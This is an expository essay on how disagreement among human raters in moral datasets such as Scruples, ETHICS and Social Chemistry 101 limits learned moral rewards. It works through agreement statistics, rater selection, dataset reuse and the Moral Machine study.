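# Disagreement among human raters in moral datasets, and the limit it sets on learned moral rewards

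## Moral labels, reward signals and measures of agreement

A moral dataset is a collection of short descriptions of conduct, each paired with a human judgment, such as that the act is wrong or that one party to a quarrel is at fault. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, counted 45 such datasets that researchers use to test language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers also use this kind of data in training, where they convert each judgment into a number that the model learns to increase. The people who supply the judgments often disagree, yet many datasets record only one answer. If a system can be tested only against that answer, how much the test can show about its knowledge of right and wrong depends on how the dataset's creators handled the disagreement.

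### From a vote to a reward

Suppose a woman finds out that her brother lied about having a degree to get his job, and she tells his employer. Five people, the raters, read this scenario, and each gives a verdict on whether she did wrong. In real datasets, raters may be paid annotators, survey respondents or forum users. Three answer "wrong" and two answer "not wrong", so the label distribution is 60% to 40%. This is a contested case, meaning one where a large minority rejects the majority label. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, "wrong", the case looks the same as one on which all five raters agreed.

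Clausen and colleagues treat scenarios and labels separately because the two can come from different sources. Scruples, a dataset from 2021, takes its stories from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and uses the forum's votes as labels. Its second part pairs actions from those stories at random and labels each pair by which action lay raters preferred. The rule for combining votes also matters. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues had trained annotators mark which moral themes a comment expresses, rather than judge an act. They counted a theme as present if at least half of a comment's annotators marked it, so a two–two tie among four annotators counts as present.

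The model is then trained with the scenario as input and the majority label as target, until its output fits the targets reasonably well. After that it can score scenarios on which nobody has voted. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a language model trained on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, a dataset of labelled scenarios, to restrain an agent that played 25 text adventure games. For each action the agent considered, the program wrote a sentence beginning with "I" and the model scored how immoral the action was. If the score passed a fixed threshold, the program subtracted 10 points from the value the agent placed on the action, which in effect banned it. In a variant, the program instead subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward whenever it took such an action. The ban cut the agent's average tally of immoral acts, weighted by severity,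 from 3.13 to 1.90 and left its progress through the games almost unchanged.

In the sister's case, a vote of three to two becomes the label "wrong", and the model is trained on that label. If the model's score then lands above the threshold, it becomes a flat penalty. The majority label leaves out the two dissenting raters, and the threshold removes whatever doubt the model still expressed. There was a practical reason for the threshold. When Hendrycks and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the score, the tally rose to 2.42 and the agent got less far in the games, which they blamed on noise in the score. Keeping the graded score would not have recovered the raters' dissent. A model trained on majority labels gives a score that reflects its confidence about the majority label, which need not match the share of raters who would call the act wrong.

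The same experiment included a version called an oracle, in which the program consulted moral annotations written into the games instead of the trained model. With the oracle, the tally fell to 0.13. These annotations were also human judgments, but made with more care and under tighter rules. Students spent six months reading the games' source code and marking actions under a written framework, which counts an act as immoral if it has bad aspects, even where other considerations could outweigh them.

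Newer designs put more steps between human judgment and the reward. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moral dilemmas by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score highly. People wrote and weighted a list of criteria for each dilemma, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model, marked sample answers against them. Because GPT-5 was too expensive to use throughout training, the researchers trained a much smaller model to copy its marks and used that model to calculate the reward. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer met, minus the weighted share of undesirable criteria that it met. The smaller model's marks matched GPT-5's 87.07% of the time on practical dilemmas and 69.21% of the time on items that require reasoning within a named philosophical theory. Human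 judgment enters this process through the criteria and their weights, without a vote, and two models stand between it and the reward.

Zhang and colleagues also report that high-reward answers to moral dilemmas are closer in meaning than high-reward answers to mathematics problems, and they conclude that moral training does not inherently need methods that preserve a variety of answers. They tie this result to how current rewards are built. This matters because a fixed checklist for each dilemma will tend to favour answers that cover the same points. There would also appear to be agreement if the people who might have written a different checklist had no part in making the reward.

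### Moral labels and mathematical answer keys

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares two standard reward designs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to give numerical scores to another model's answers. Such a model usually turns choices between answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, discussed later. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checking function replaces the reward model. The simplest one compares the answer *y* with a known answer *y\** and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker runs the code.

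A moral verifier would be a procedure that marks moral answers as correct or incorrect, as a mathematical checker does for mathematical answers. The mathematical checker's verdict does not depend on who is asked. People make mistakes when they write answer keys, but if a key gives 41 for a sum that comes to 42, anyone can redo the addition and correct the key. The label on the sister's case cannot be checked this way, and asking more raters may produce a different label. A good argument might show that the majority was mistaken about her, but no component of the training process can work through that argument and return a result.

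The format of a question can hide where its stored answer came from. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides training prompts into "anchors", whose answers a rule can check, and open-ended variants, which need a less reliable model as judge. Its training method pulls performance on the open-ended prompts toward performance on the anchors. The paper applies this method to safety, school mathematics and moral reasoning. For moral reasoning, the anchors are unambiguous scenarios from a dataset called MoralChoice. A rule can compare a chosen option with the stored one as exactly in morals as in mathematics. But the stored answer in mathematics comes from arithmetic, while the moral one comes from lay raters, according to Clausen and colleagues' inventory. This may do little harm on scenarios chosen because hardly anyone would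 dispute them. Still, calling an answer "verifiable" means only that a rule can compare it with the stored one, and doesn't establish why the stored one should count as correct.

Fixing the moral theory in advance makes the check more principled. *MoralReason* (2025) starts from 680 human-annotated, high-ambiguity scenarios and adds reasoning written from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical standpoints (roughly, judging by consequences for welfare, by duties and by character). The reward depends on both the decision and how well the reasoning fits the chosen framework. Such a checker can test whether an answer is a competent utilitarian one. It can't test whether utilitarianism gives the right answer about the sister, because the method treats that question as settled before training starts.

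### What people judge and what is right

A moral label can have a descriptive target, which is what people in fact judge, or a normative target, which is what is actually right. Votes are direct evidence of what people judge, but they are evidence of what is right only if we also assume that these raters tend to judge cases of this kind correctly.

Clausen and colleagues find that builders of datasets often don't make their target clear. Of the 45 datasets, nine name a moral theory without defining it and eight more give no theoretical basis at all. For three, the researchers could not establish whether the data are normative or descriptive. They criticize ETHICS most sharply. It is presented as an implementation of normative theories, such as utilitarianism and deontology, but anonymous workers on a crowdsourcing site wrote many of its examples. The researchers conclude that ETHICS is in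 effect descriptive data labelled as normative. The problem extends well beyond ETHICS, since more than half of the 45 datasets derive from earlier ones in the collection, chiefly ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "accuracy". A model that matches 85% of majority labels has 85% accuracy in the statistical sense, but readers can easily take this to mean that it is right about morality 85% of the time. Clausen and colleagues recommend "agreement" instead, which seems plainly better for labels that come from votes.

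The normative reading, which assumes that raters judge correctly, still has some merit. Almost everybody thinks wanton killing is wrong, and few would call it a mistake to treat that near-unanimity as some evidence. Someone who builds a game-playing agent also doesn't need a theory of ethics to label theft as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues take roughly this view of their own annotations. They consider them good enough to expose rewards that encourage cruelty, but not a set of absolute judgments, and not for use in deployed systems. The assumption is most plausible where raters agree and the act is familiar. It is hard to defend on a contested case, because the two groups of raters cannot both be right about the same question, and the dataset gives no reason to favour one group except its size.

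### Three questions about a ceiling

The claim that disagreement puts a ceiling on what a moral verifier can learn combines three separate questions, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

The score ceiling is the highest score any predictor could reach against a given set of labels, and it depends on what the dataset stores. When a group of raters splits 60–40 over the sister, no predictor can correctly guess the verdict of one rater drawn from that group more than 60% of the time. But a predictor can match a stored majority label every time, so a score against that label doesn't reflect the disagreement.

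How well the labels represent a population's views depends on how many raters there were and how they were chosen. If the population splits 60–40 and a dataset draws five people from it at random, the majority of the five will side with the population's minority about 32% of the time. The majority of a thousand random raters would almost always match the population's majority, and their votes would give a close estimate of the 60–40 split, but the best guess at a single rater's verdict would still be right only 60% of the time. Random sampling is also a generous assumption. Trager and colleagues' annotators were all undergraduates at one private university, more liberal and from richer families than the average American. A model could match such labels perfectly but have learned mostly the views of a few students.

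No number of raters can settle whether a population's moral views are correct. Clausen and colleagues point out that even perfect representation of a population would not by itself give correct moral answers.

A statistical model of labelling helps to show why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with several sources of variation. In its fuller form, the answer that rater *i* gives on case *j* at time *t* depends on these quantities:

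- μ, the reading of case *j* that the population shares;
- δ, rater *i*'s stable departure from that reading on this case;
- β, how hard or ambiguous the case is for everyone;
- ρ, rater *i*'s general tendency across cases, such as strictness;
- σ, momentary slips from tiredness or distraction.

The simpler version leaves out δ, so every case has one true answer and all disagreement is error of some kind. In the fuller version, each rater has their own true answer, μ + δ, and errs only by failing to express it. The same split vote over the sister could arise because one rater misread the scenario (σ), because the scenario doesn't say whether the brother's job affects anyone's safety (β), or because the raters weigh loyalty and honesty differently (δ).

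Separating the sources of disagreement takes more data than a single round of votes. Chew and colleagues used 500 items on which four annotators each decided whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, the same annotators judged their own earlier answers and those of the others. When an error meant departing from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. When it meant giving an answer that the annotator did not later accept as valid, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for the rest. So a good part of the apparent error on ambiguous items came from annotators holding to a reading that others did not share. This evidence is only suggestive for ethics, because the task was logical inference and the researchers derived their marker of ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which inflates its link with departures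 from consensus.

The term most relevant to correctness is μ, and the application to real data uses the annotators' consensus in its place. If every rater shares the same prejudice, that prejudice becomes part of μ, and the model does not count it as an error.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs who give the same answer, averaged over cases. When *n* raters judge a case and *v* of them choose a given answer, the agreement on that case is

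Σ *v*(*v* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1),

with the sum running over the possible answers. For the sister's case this comes to (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.40. A four–one split gives 0.60, a unanimous vote 1.

Raw agreement is easy to read but flatters raters who have a favourite answer. Two people who say "wrong" to nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the scenarios. Chance-corrected statistics try to remove this. Write *A* for raw agreement and *C* for the agreement to expect if each rater answered at random while keeping to the same overall mix of answers. Then

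κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa compute chance agreement, *C*, differently. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses the share of each answer that each rater gives. If the first labels a share *p* of cases "wrong" and the second a share *q*, then *C* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. It pools all the ratings, finds the overall share of each answer, and sets *C* to the sum of the squares of those shares.

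Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D* / *E*.

Here *D* is the average distance between two ratings of the same case, and *E* is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole dataset. With *N* ratings in all, *E* is the sum of distances over all ordered pairs of ratings, divided by *N*(*N* − 1). *D* is calculated by summing the distances over the ordered pairs within each case, dividing each case's sum by one less than its number of raters, adding up the results and dividing by *N*. For plain categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and alpha is then very close to Fleiss' kappa. On a scale from "fine" to "terrible", the distance can increase the further apart two answers are. Alpha can also be used when cases have different numbers of raters, as long as each has at least two.

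The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, PABAK for short, replaces the estimate of chance with a constant. For two possible answers it assumes *C* = 0.5, which gives

PABAK = 2*A* − 1,

and for *k* answers it is (*kA* − 1) / (*k* − 1). It therefore contains exactly the same information as raw agreement, on another scale.

A small example shows why such an adjustment is needed. Two raters judge 1,000 cases in each of two datasets and agree on 90% of the cases in each. In the first dataset, each rater labels half the cases morally wrong, and in the second, each labels 95% morally wrong.

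| | Each rater calls 50% wrong | Each rater calls 95% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "wrong" | 450 | 900 |
| Both say "not wrong" | 450 | 0 |
| They differ | 100 | 100 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second dataset, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly above the observed agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are also about −0.05. Although the raters disagree on the same number of cases in both datasets, kappa is respectable in the first and negative in the second.

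Trager and colleagues had this problem in their corpus. Most of the comments express no moral theme, and the rarest theme, purity, appears in 323 of 16,123 comments, or 2%. Fleiss' kappa was low for most themes, but PABAK on the same annotations was medium to high. Trager and colleagues attribute the gap to the rarity of positive cases and use PABAK for that reason. Some gap is unavoidable at a rate of 2%. If two annotators each marked 2% of comments and agreed on 98% of them overall, kappa would be 0.49 and PABAK 0.96.

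The kappa of −0.05 for the second dataset in the table still reflects a real disagreement, which PABAK hides. Each rater judged 50 acts to be not wrong, but they did not agree on any of them. The raters agree well on the obvious wrongs, but a moral verifier meant to recognise the exceptions would have nothing to learn from their labels. Reporting the mix of answers and the agreement on each answer separately would be more informative than reporting kappa or PABAK alone.

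A low kappa does not by itself prove that people disagree deeply about morality. It can also result from lopsided answers, careless raters, vague wording or a researcher's decision to collect only hard dilemmas. Sometimes the raters were not asked for their own verdict. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of −0.032 among human raters of everyday moral rules, but those raters were estimating how many other people would agree with a rule.

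A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are correct. It can result from how a project selects its raters. Trager and colleagues trained 27 annotators for two months and then kept five, partly because of their agreement scores, though they warned that too much emphasis on agreement suppresses real variation in moral response. Raters may also agree because they share an error. For example, a panel of slaveholders could have reached a high kappa on whether it is wrong to own people.

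A model can also become more consistent with itself without agreeing more with a benchmark's labels. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained in a tournament of moral arguments with itself as the judge. Training halved the rate at which its decisions flipped when only the presentation of a dilemma changed. On held-out benchmarks, however, its accuracy fell, and it became more willing to accept the framing that a question supplied. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmarks' own labels, so the fall shows that the model's moral judgment got worse only if there is some independent reason to trust those labels.

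## How far raters agree in crowdsourced moral datasets

How often two people agree about a moral case depends a good deal on the question they are asked. Voters on a forum say who was at fault in a quarrel. Paid workers pick the worse of two unrelated acts, or guess what share of the public would accept a rule. Trained annotators mark which moral themes a tweet expresses, without making a moral judgment themselves. Agreement figures from these tasks measure different things, and they also depend on which raters and cases the researchers kept.

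### Forum votes on who was in the wrong

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) is the clearest example of a dataset of verdicts. It contains 626,714 Reddit votes on 32,766 stories in which narrators describe something they did or are thinking of doing. Voters choose one of five abbreviations, which mean that the narrator is wrong, the other party is wrong, everybody is wrong, nobody is wrong, or the voter needs more information. The median story has eight votes, but the mean is about 19 because a few stories drew thousands.

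In one story, the narrator shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven voters sided with the narrator. In another, which Clausen and colleagues reprint, a smoker walked down a flight of stairs to avoid a disabled homeless man asking for cigarettes. Seven voters sided with the smoker and four against. Both stories have the same majority label, but raw agreement is 1 for the salesperson story and (7 × 6 + 4 × 3) / (11 × 10), or 0.49, for the smoker story.

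That label is "other", meaning that the other party is in the wrong. If the label is taken literally, seven people blamed a salesperson for knocking on a door, and seven blamed a man in a wheelchair for wanting a cigarette. It seems more likely that many of them meant only that the narrator had done nothing wrong. If so, the 7–0 votes show real agreement about the narrator but very little about the other party, and a model trained on the label as written learns to blame people whom the voters may not have blamed.

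"Other" receives 54.4% of the votes, "author" 29.8%, and the remaining three answers about 16% combined. Two votes drawn at random from the pool would therefore match about 40% of the time, so agreement among votes on the same story is meaningful only if it exceeds that rate.

Lourie and colleagues scored people's predictions of the labels using F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of predictions of that answer that are correct with the share of its true instances that were predicted. Averaged over the five answers, people scored 0.49 on the test stories, while random guesses in proportion to the votes scored 0.19. The average can be low even when people predict the common answers well, because it gives the rarest answer, with 2% of the votes, the same weight as the most common. For example, people who scored 0.8 and 0.7 on the two common answers and 0.3 on each of the three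 rare ones would average 0.48. Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the best possible predictor would score well above 0.49.

Several features of the forum push agreement up or down for reasons that have little to do with morality:

- Voters can read other people's comments before they reply, although the comments appear below the reply form. The researchers kept only direct replies to the post, partly to make the votes more independent, but this can't undo any influence that earlier comments had.
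- Voters hear one side of the quarrel. A different account from the salesperson might have split the vote.
- A program read the votes out of free text. When the researchers checked 625 comments by hand, its F1 averaged 92% over the five answers, so some apparent dissenters are simply people whose comments the program misread.
- Eight votes are few. If a population divides evenly between two answers, a sample of eight will still split 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

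The small number of votes per story matters most when using Scruples to find contested cases, because many evenly divided cases will look fairly settled and some settled ones will look divided. Votes pooled across all stories measure how common disagreement is more reliably than the votes on a single story measure disagreement about that story.

### Choosing the worse of two acts

The second part of Scruples uses a simpler question. Lourie and colleagues cut each story down to a phrase describing the act, paired the phrases at random, and asked five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, which act was less ethical. This produced 10,000 pairs. They collected five more ratings for each pair set aside for testing and development, to estimate human performance.

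People did much better here, with an F1 of 0.80. Because the two answers are about equally common, this score means people matched the label on roughly four pairs in five, compared with about half by guessing.

Part of the improvement may come from the pairwise format. In one pair, all five workers judged that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Probably few of them thought either act was wrong. People can agree on which of two acts is worse while disagreeing about whether either is wrong, or while thinking the comparison trivial. Conversely, two people who both condemn lying and stealing may differ over which is worse. Random pairing also makes it unlikely that anyone would have to choose between the two acts, so the pairs contain few real dilemmas.

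Even a unanimous vote of five raters doesn't show that nearly everyone agrees. If 80% of a population would choose one answer, five random raters will all choose it about a third of the time. Lourie and colleagues put 20 pairs to another 1,000 workers, which is enough to measure a split precisely, but those pairs are a tiny part of the collection.

### Rules of thumb and guesses about other people

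For *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 of the rules behind people's verdicts. They showed crowd workers 104,000 one-sentence situations and asked for one to five rules of thumb about each, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Because a worker could write several rules for one situation, the dataset often contains rules that conflict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is against injuring people and another says it's OK to want revenge. The dataset preserves conflicts between rules that a majority label would erase, but it doesn't show how many people would side with each rule.

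Workers then annotated the rules. In one step, they placed an act on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Forbes and colleagues told them to transcribe the judgment already in the rule rather than give their own. Workers could express disagreement only through a separate question, which asked "What portion of people probably agree" with the rule. The options ran from under 1%, through about 50% for controversial rules, to over 90%.

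Suppose a worker sees the rule "It's wrong to report your brother to his employer" but thinks the sister in the earlier example did the right thing. The worker still records the judgment as "bad", because that is the judgment the rule expresses. If the worker also believes that most people would accept the rule, they answer "75–90%" to the next question. Both answers follow the instructions, but neither records whether the worker agrees with the rule.

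Most of the rules also have only one rater, so agreement on them can't be computed. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of annotations for 292,000 rules, but about 20,000 of those sets went to a subset of 400 rules, each annotated by 50 workers. The other rules average about 1.2 sets each.

Galarnyk and colleagues report an alpha of −0.032 for the question about other people, on the 400-rule subset. This does not prove that Americans share no everyday morality, because alpha can be near zero even when workers give similar answers. If 25 workers answered "75–90%" and 25 answered "over 90%" on every one of the 400 rules, every worker would believe that at least three-quarters of people accept every rule, and might well accept them all too. Alpha would still be about −0.02, because answers to the same rule would differ as much as answers to different rules.

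The published alpha is also below −0.02, the lowest value possible under the usual measures of distance when every item has 50 ratings. It probably reflects incomplete ratings, a variant of the formula or an error. The rough finding is still that, by this measure, knowing which rule a worker was reading hardly helps to predict the worker's estimate.

The workers' estimates partly reflect their own views. Galarnyk and colleagues cite research finding that people often overestimate how many others share their opinions, so a worker who rejects a rule may also give a lower estimate. However, the workers' own views can't be recovered from the estimates.

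### Obvious cases and deliberate dilemmas

ETHICS matters here mainly because many later datasets reuse it. English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in North America and Great Britain wrote all the scenarios for its sections on justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. The commonsense section combines crowdsourced scenarios with Reddit posts. Depending on the section, a label may record whether an excuse is reasonable, whether a character trait fits a description, which of two experiences is more pleasant, or whether an act is morally wrong.

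The examples that Clausen and colleagues reprint are mostly easy. The labels mark it as wrong for one narrator to talk loudly in a crowded cinema, and as not wrong for another to take a passport to board a plane. The utilitarian section ranks a clear view from a roof as more pleasant than a cloudy one. Clausen and colleagues object that such items are more like tests of common sense, etiquette or personal preference than of moral judgment. Easy items also raise the average level of agreement, but agreement on them does not show how raters would judge a hard case.

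The moral scenarios in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, are derived from ETHICS, and their wording makes the restriction to easy cases explicit. The test-taker must judge whether the main character does something *clearly* wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020. Naming a population and a date makes this a more careful question than "is it wrong?", but the word "clearly" lets people who disagree about a borderline act give the same answer. Someone who thinks the act is permissible and someone who thinks it is somewhat wrong can both say that it is not clearly wrong.

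MoralChoice separates easy cases from hard ones. Its builders had a language model write low-ambiguity scenarios without examples and high-ambiguity ones with examples written by scholars. Crowd workers checked and labelled the results. CMoralEval, a Chinese dataset, similarly separates ordinary moral scenarios from dilemmas. Its builders based their conception of morality on Confucianism and the civic morality that the Chinese Communist Party defines, so a case that is unambiguous by that standard can still divide people who don't share it.

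Separate agreement figures for easy and hard cases are more informative than a single figure for the whole dataset, because the single figure depends on the mix of cases, which the dataset's builders choose. If raw agreement is 0.95 on the easy cases and 0.55 on the hard ones, a dataset with equal numbers of each has an overall agreement of 0.75. Adding easy cases until they make up 90% of the dataset raises that to 0.91, even though agreement on each kind of case is unchanged.

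The Commonsense Norm Bank, which was used to train a moral question-answering model called Delphi, reuses judgments from earlier projects, including rules from Social Chemistry and annotated social media posts about bias. Each Social Chemistry rule usually has only one set of annotations. Combining these rules with other material covers more subjects but doesn't add a second set of annotations for any rule.

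UniMoral recruited annotators for each language and gave them professionally translated questionnaires about their moral outlook, so researchers can test whether people who disagree about a case also differ in general outlook. The scenarios come from Reddit, psychological studies and language models, and Clausen and colleagues doubt that they represent much cultural diversity. Annotators from several countries who agree about a quarrel between American roommates may still disagree about situations that arise in their own countries.

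### Labels for moral themes

Clausen and colleagues rightly leave theme-labelled corpora out of their 45 datasets. The level of agreement on themes doesn't show whether annotators agree on verdicts. Two annotators can agree that a tweet appeals to loyalty while one admires the sentiment and the other finds it repellent. They can also share a verdict on the tweet but disagree about whether it concerns loyalty or authority.

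The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, labelled by 23 trained annotators for five moral themes. Most tweets received three or four annotations, according to *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026). The themes come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that people's moral beliefs rest on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each theme can appear in a tweet as a virtue or as the matching vice, or be absent. Ren and colleagues found low to moderate agreement between annotators on all five themes, as measured by alpha, with noticeably less agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness.

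They suggest that the lower figures reflect greater subjectivity. That may be right, but authority, loyalty and purity are also the three rarest themes. Purity accounts for 9% of annotations and care for 20%. If one ignores the difference between virtue and vice, two random annotations would match about 83% of the time on purity and 68% on care, so a few stray marks lower alpha more on purity. Trager and colleagues had the same problem with their Reddit corpus. To separate rarity from subjectivity, one would have to compare how often annotators confirm each other's positive marks with how common those marks are.

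Each Twitter annotator also labelled only about a seventh of the tweets on average, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. Alpha can only compare people who judged the same item, so it provides no direct evidence about agreement between those groups. Still, carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that a model given each annotator's identity predicted individual labels considerably better than one without it.

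The table covers the collections in which raters can be compared to some extent. It also includes the bulk of Social Chemistry, where such comparison is mostly impossible.

| Collection | What the label records | Who judged | Raters per case | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, stories | Verdict | Forum users | Median 8 | Who is in the wrong? | Human F1 0.49 over five answers |
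| Scruples, pairs | Verdict | Screened crowd workers | 5, or 10 in the test and development sets | Which act is less ethical? | Human F1 0.80 over two answers |
| Social Chemistry, 400 rules | Guess about others | Crowd workers in the United States | 50 | What portion of people agree with the rule? | Alpha −0.032 |
| Social Chemistry, other rules | Guess about others | Crowd workers in the United States | Mostly 1 | What portion of people agree with the rule? | None possible with one rater |
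| Twitter corpus | Theme | 23 trained annotators | 3 to 8, mostly 3 or 4 | Which moral themes does the tweet express? | Low to moderate alpha |
| Reddit corpus | Theme | Trained undergraduates | Up to 5 | Which moral themes does the comment express? | Low kappa on most themes, medium to high PABAK |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other. An F1 of 0.80 on two answers and an alpha near zero on a five-point scale of estimates have no common unit, and the alpha doesn't measure moral agreement, because those raters weren't giving their own verdicts. Raters gave their own verdicts only in the two Scruples rows. Those rows differ in the question, the length of the text and the raters, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.80 shouldn't be attributed entirely to any one of them.

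### Agreement by selection

Lourie and colleagues vetted workers before letting them contribute to the pairs in Scruples. They used a program called MACE, which scores each worker's reliability by how well the worker's answers agree with other people's. This vetting makes sense because some workers on paid platforms click at random, and their answers would make any group look more divided than it is.

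A sincere dissenter can look much like a careless worker. Suppose that on a set of contested cases 80% of workers always answer "wrong" and 20% always answer "not wrong". Two random workers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If the screening removes the minority, agreement rises to 1, even though the remaining workers are no more careful than before, and the disagreement no longer appears in the labels. In practice the effect will be smaller, since most dissenters disagree with the majority only on some cases. Trager and colleagues may also have removed sincere dissenters when they kept five of 27 trained annotators, partly for their agreement scores.

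Filtering the cases has a similar effect. In a collection where half the cases would split the population 95–5 and half would split it 60–40, a builder might ask five people about each case and keep only those with a unanimous vote. The builder would then keep about 77% of the 95–5 cases and about 9% of the 60–40 cases.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 60–40 cases | 50% | 10% |
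| Average raw agreement among the five raters | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Chance that a new rater accepts the majority label | 74% | 91% |

The filter makes the labels better predictors of other people's judgments. But the perfect agreement in the second column results from the rule for keeping cases, and a new rater would still reject about one label in eleven. Measuring the remaining disagreement requires ratings from people who had no part in the filtering.

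Instructions to workers can select for agreement before anyone votes. Forbes and colleagues asked their workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old, and let them skip situations they marked as dark, disturbing or controversial. This is a reasonable way to collect everyday norms and spare workers distress, but the resulting rules will lean towards matters on which adults expect little argument, even if the same adults disagree about abortion or euthanasia.

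### How many datasets there really are

Clausen and colleagues link 27 of the 45 datasets in their survey through reuse, chiefly of ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101, so the collection is a narrower base of evidence than its size suggests. Some projects copied part of another's material, and others only used it as examples for their own writers or models. They name nine datasets that build on ETHICS and nine that directly incorporate rules from Social Chemistry, including three that do both.

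The three sources also overlap, since all of them draw on the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Forbes and colleagues took 30,000 of their situations from the post titles in Scruples but did not use the votes. Of the 45 datasets, 18 contain Reddit material, and Clausen and colleagues describe Reddit's users as a biased sample, mainly young men in North America.

Suppose a developer tests a model on the nine datasets that build on ETHICS and reports high agreement with the labels on each. If the scores have equal variance and each pair has correlation *r*, the average of *k* scores carries as much information as

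*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With nine scores and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the true value will vary, because some of these datasets contain a great deal besides ETHICS. Where the shared part is large, though, nine good results are little better than one, and an unrepresentative label in the original counts nine times.

Translation creates new datasets from old ones in the same way. MMLU's moral scenarios come from ETHICS, OpenAI published a translated version of MMLU called MMMLU, and ten of the 14 human-translated languages in Global-MMLU come from that version. Clausen and colleagues found an item in which the French narrator turns the radio up to match the neighbour's noise, while the German narrator does it to stop the neighbour sleeping. People could reasonably judge those two acts differently. If the translations keep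 the original answer key, both versions carry a label that came from neither French nor German speakers.

The other 18 datasets are not derived in this way, but not all of them add new human verdicts. UniMoral takes some of its stories from the same Reddit forum. Language models supplied labels for the game scenarios in Machiavelli and the film scripts in CharMoral, so agreement with those labels is agreement with another model. WorldValuesBench and IndieValueCatalog are more useful for judging how far people differ, because their answers come from the World Values Survey, which aims for representative samples of whole populations and records who the respondents are.

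## The Moral Machine and other cross-cultural dilemma studies

Votes from Reddit users and American crowd workers can't show how people in other countries judge the same cases. To compare countries, researchers have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody will die whatever happens and the rater decides who. The largest study of this kind used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

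### How the Moral Machine works

In each dilemma, the car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a female doctor and a dog. The rater sees both outcomes as pictures, with an optional text description, and clicks the one they prefer.

The site shows dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six attributes, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, the two groups match person for person except that one is younger, so a boy might be paired with a man, or a woman with an elderly woman. In every scene, the program also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

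To measure how much an attribute matters, Awad and colleagues estimated its average marginal component effect, a standard quantity in surveys that vary several features at once. For age, it is

effect = (younger groups spared / younger groups shown) − (older groups spared / older groups shown).

Suppose raters judge 1,000 age dilemmas and spare the younger group in 745 of them. The effect is 0.745 − 0.255, or 0.49, which is the worldwide figure the researchers report. Each dilemma forces a choice between two groups, so an effect of *d* means that a share (1 + *d*)/2 of decisions spared the favoured group. The other features were assigned at random to keep them from distorting the result. For example, younger groups were as likely as older ones to be in the path of a swerving car. Where the design was unbalanced, the researchers reweighted the data or used only comparable dilemmas.

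Age had the third-largest effect, after the preferences for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives over fewer. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with an effect of 0.06, meaning that 53% of decisions favoured inaction and 47% swerving.

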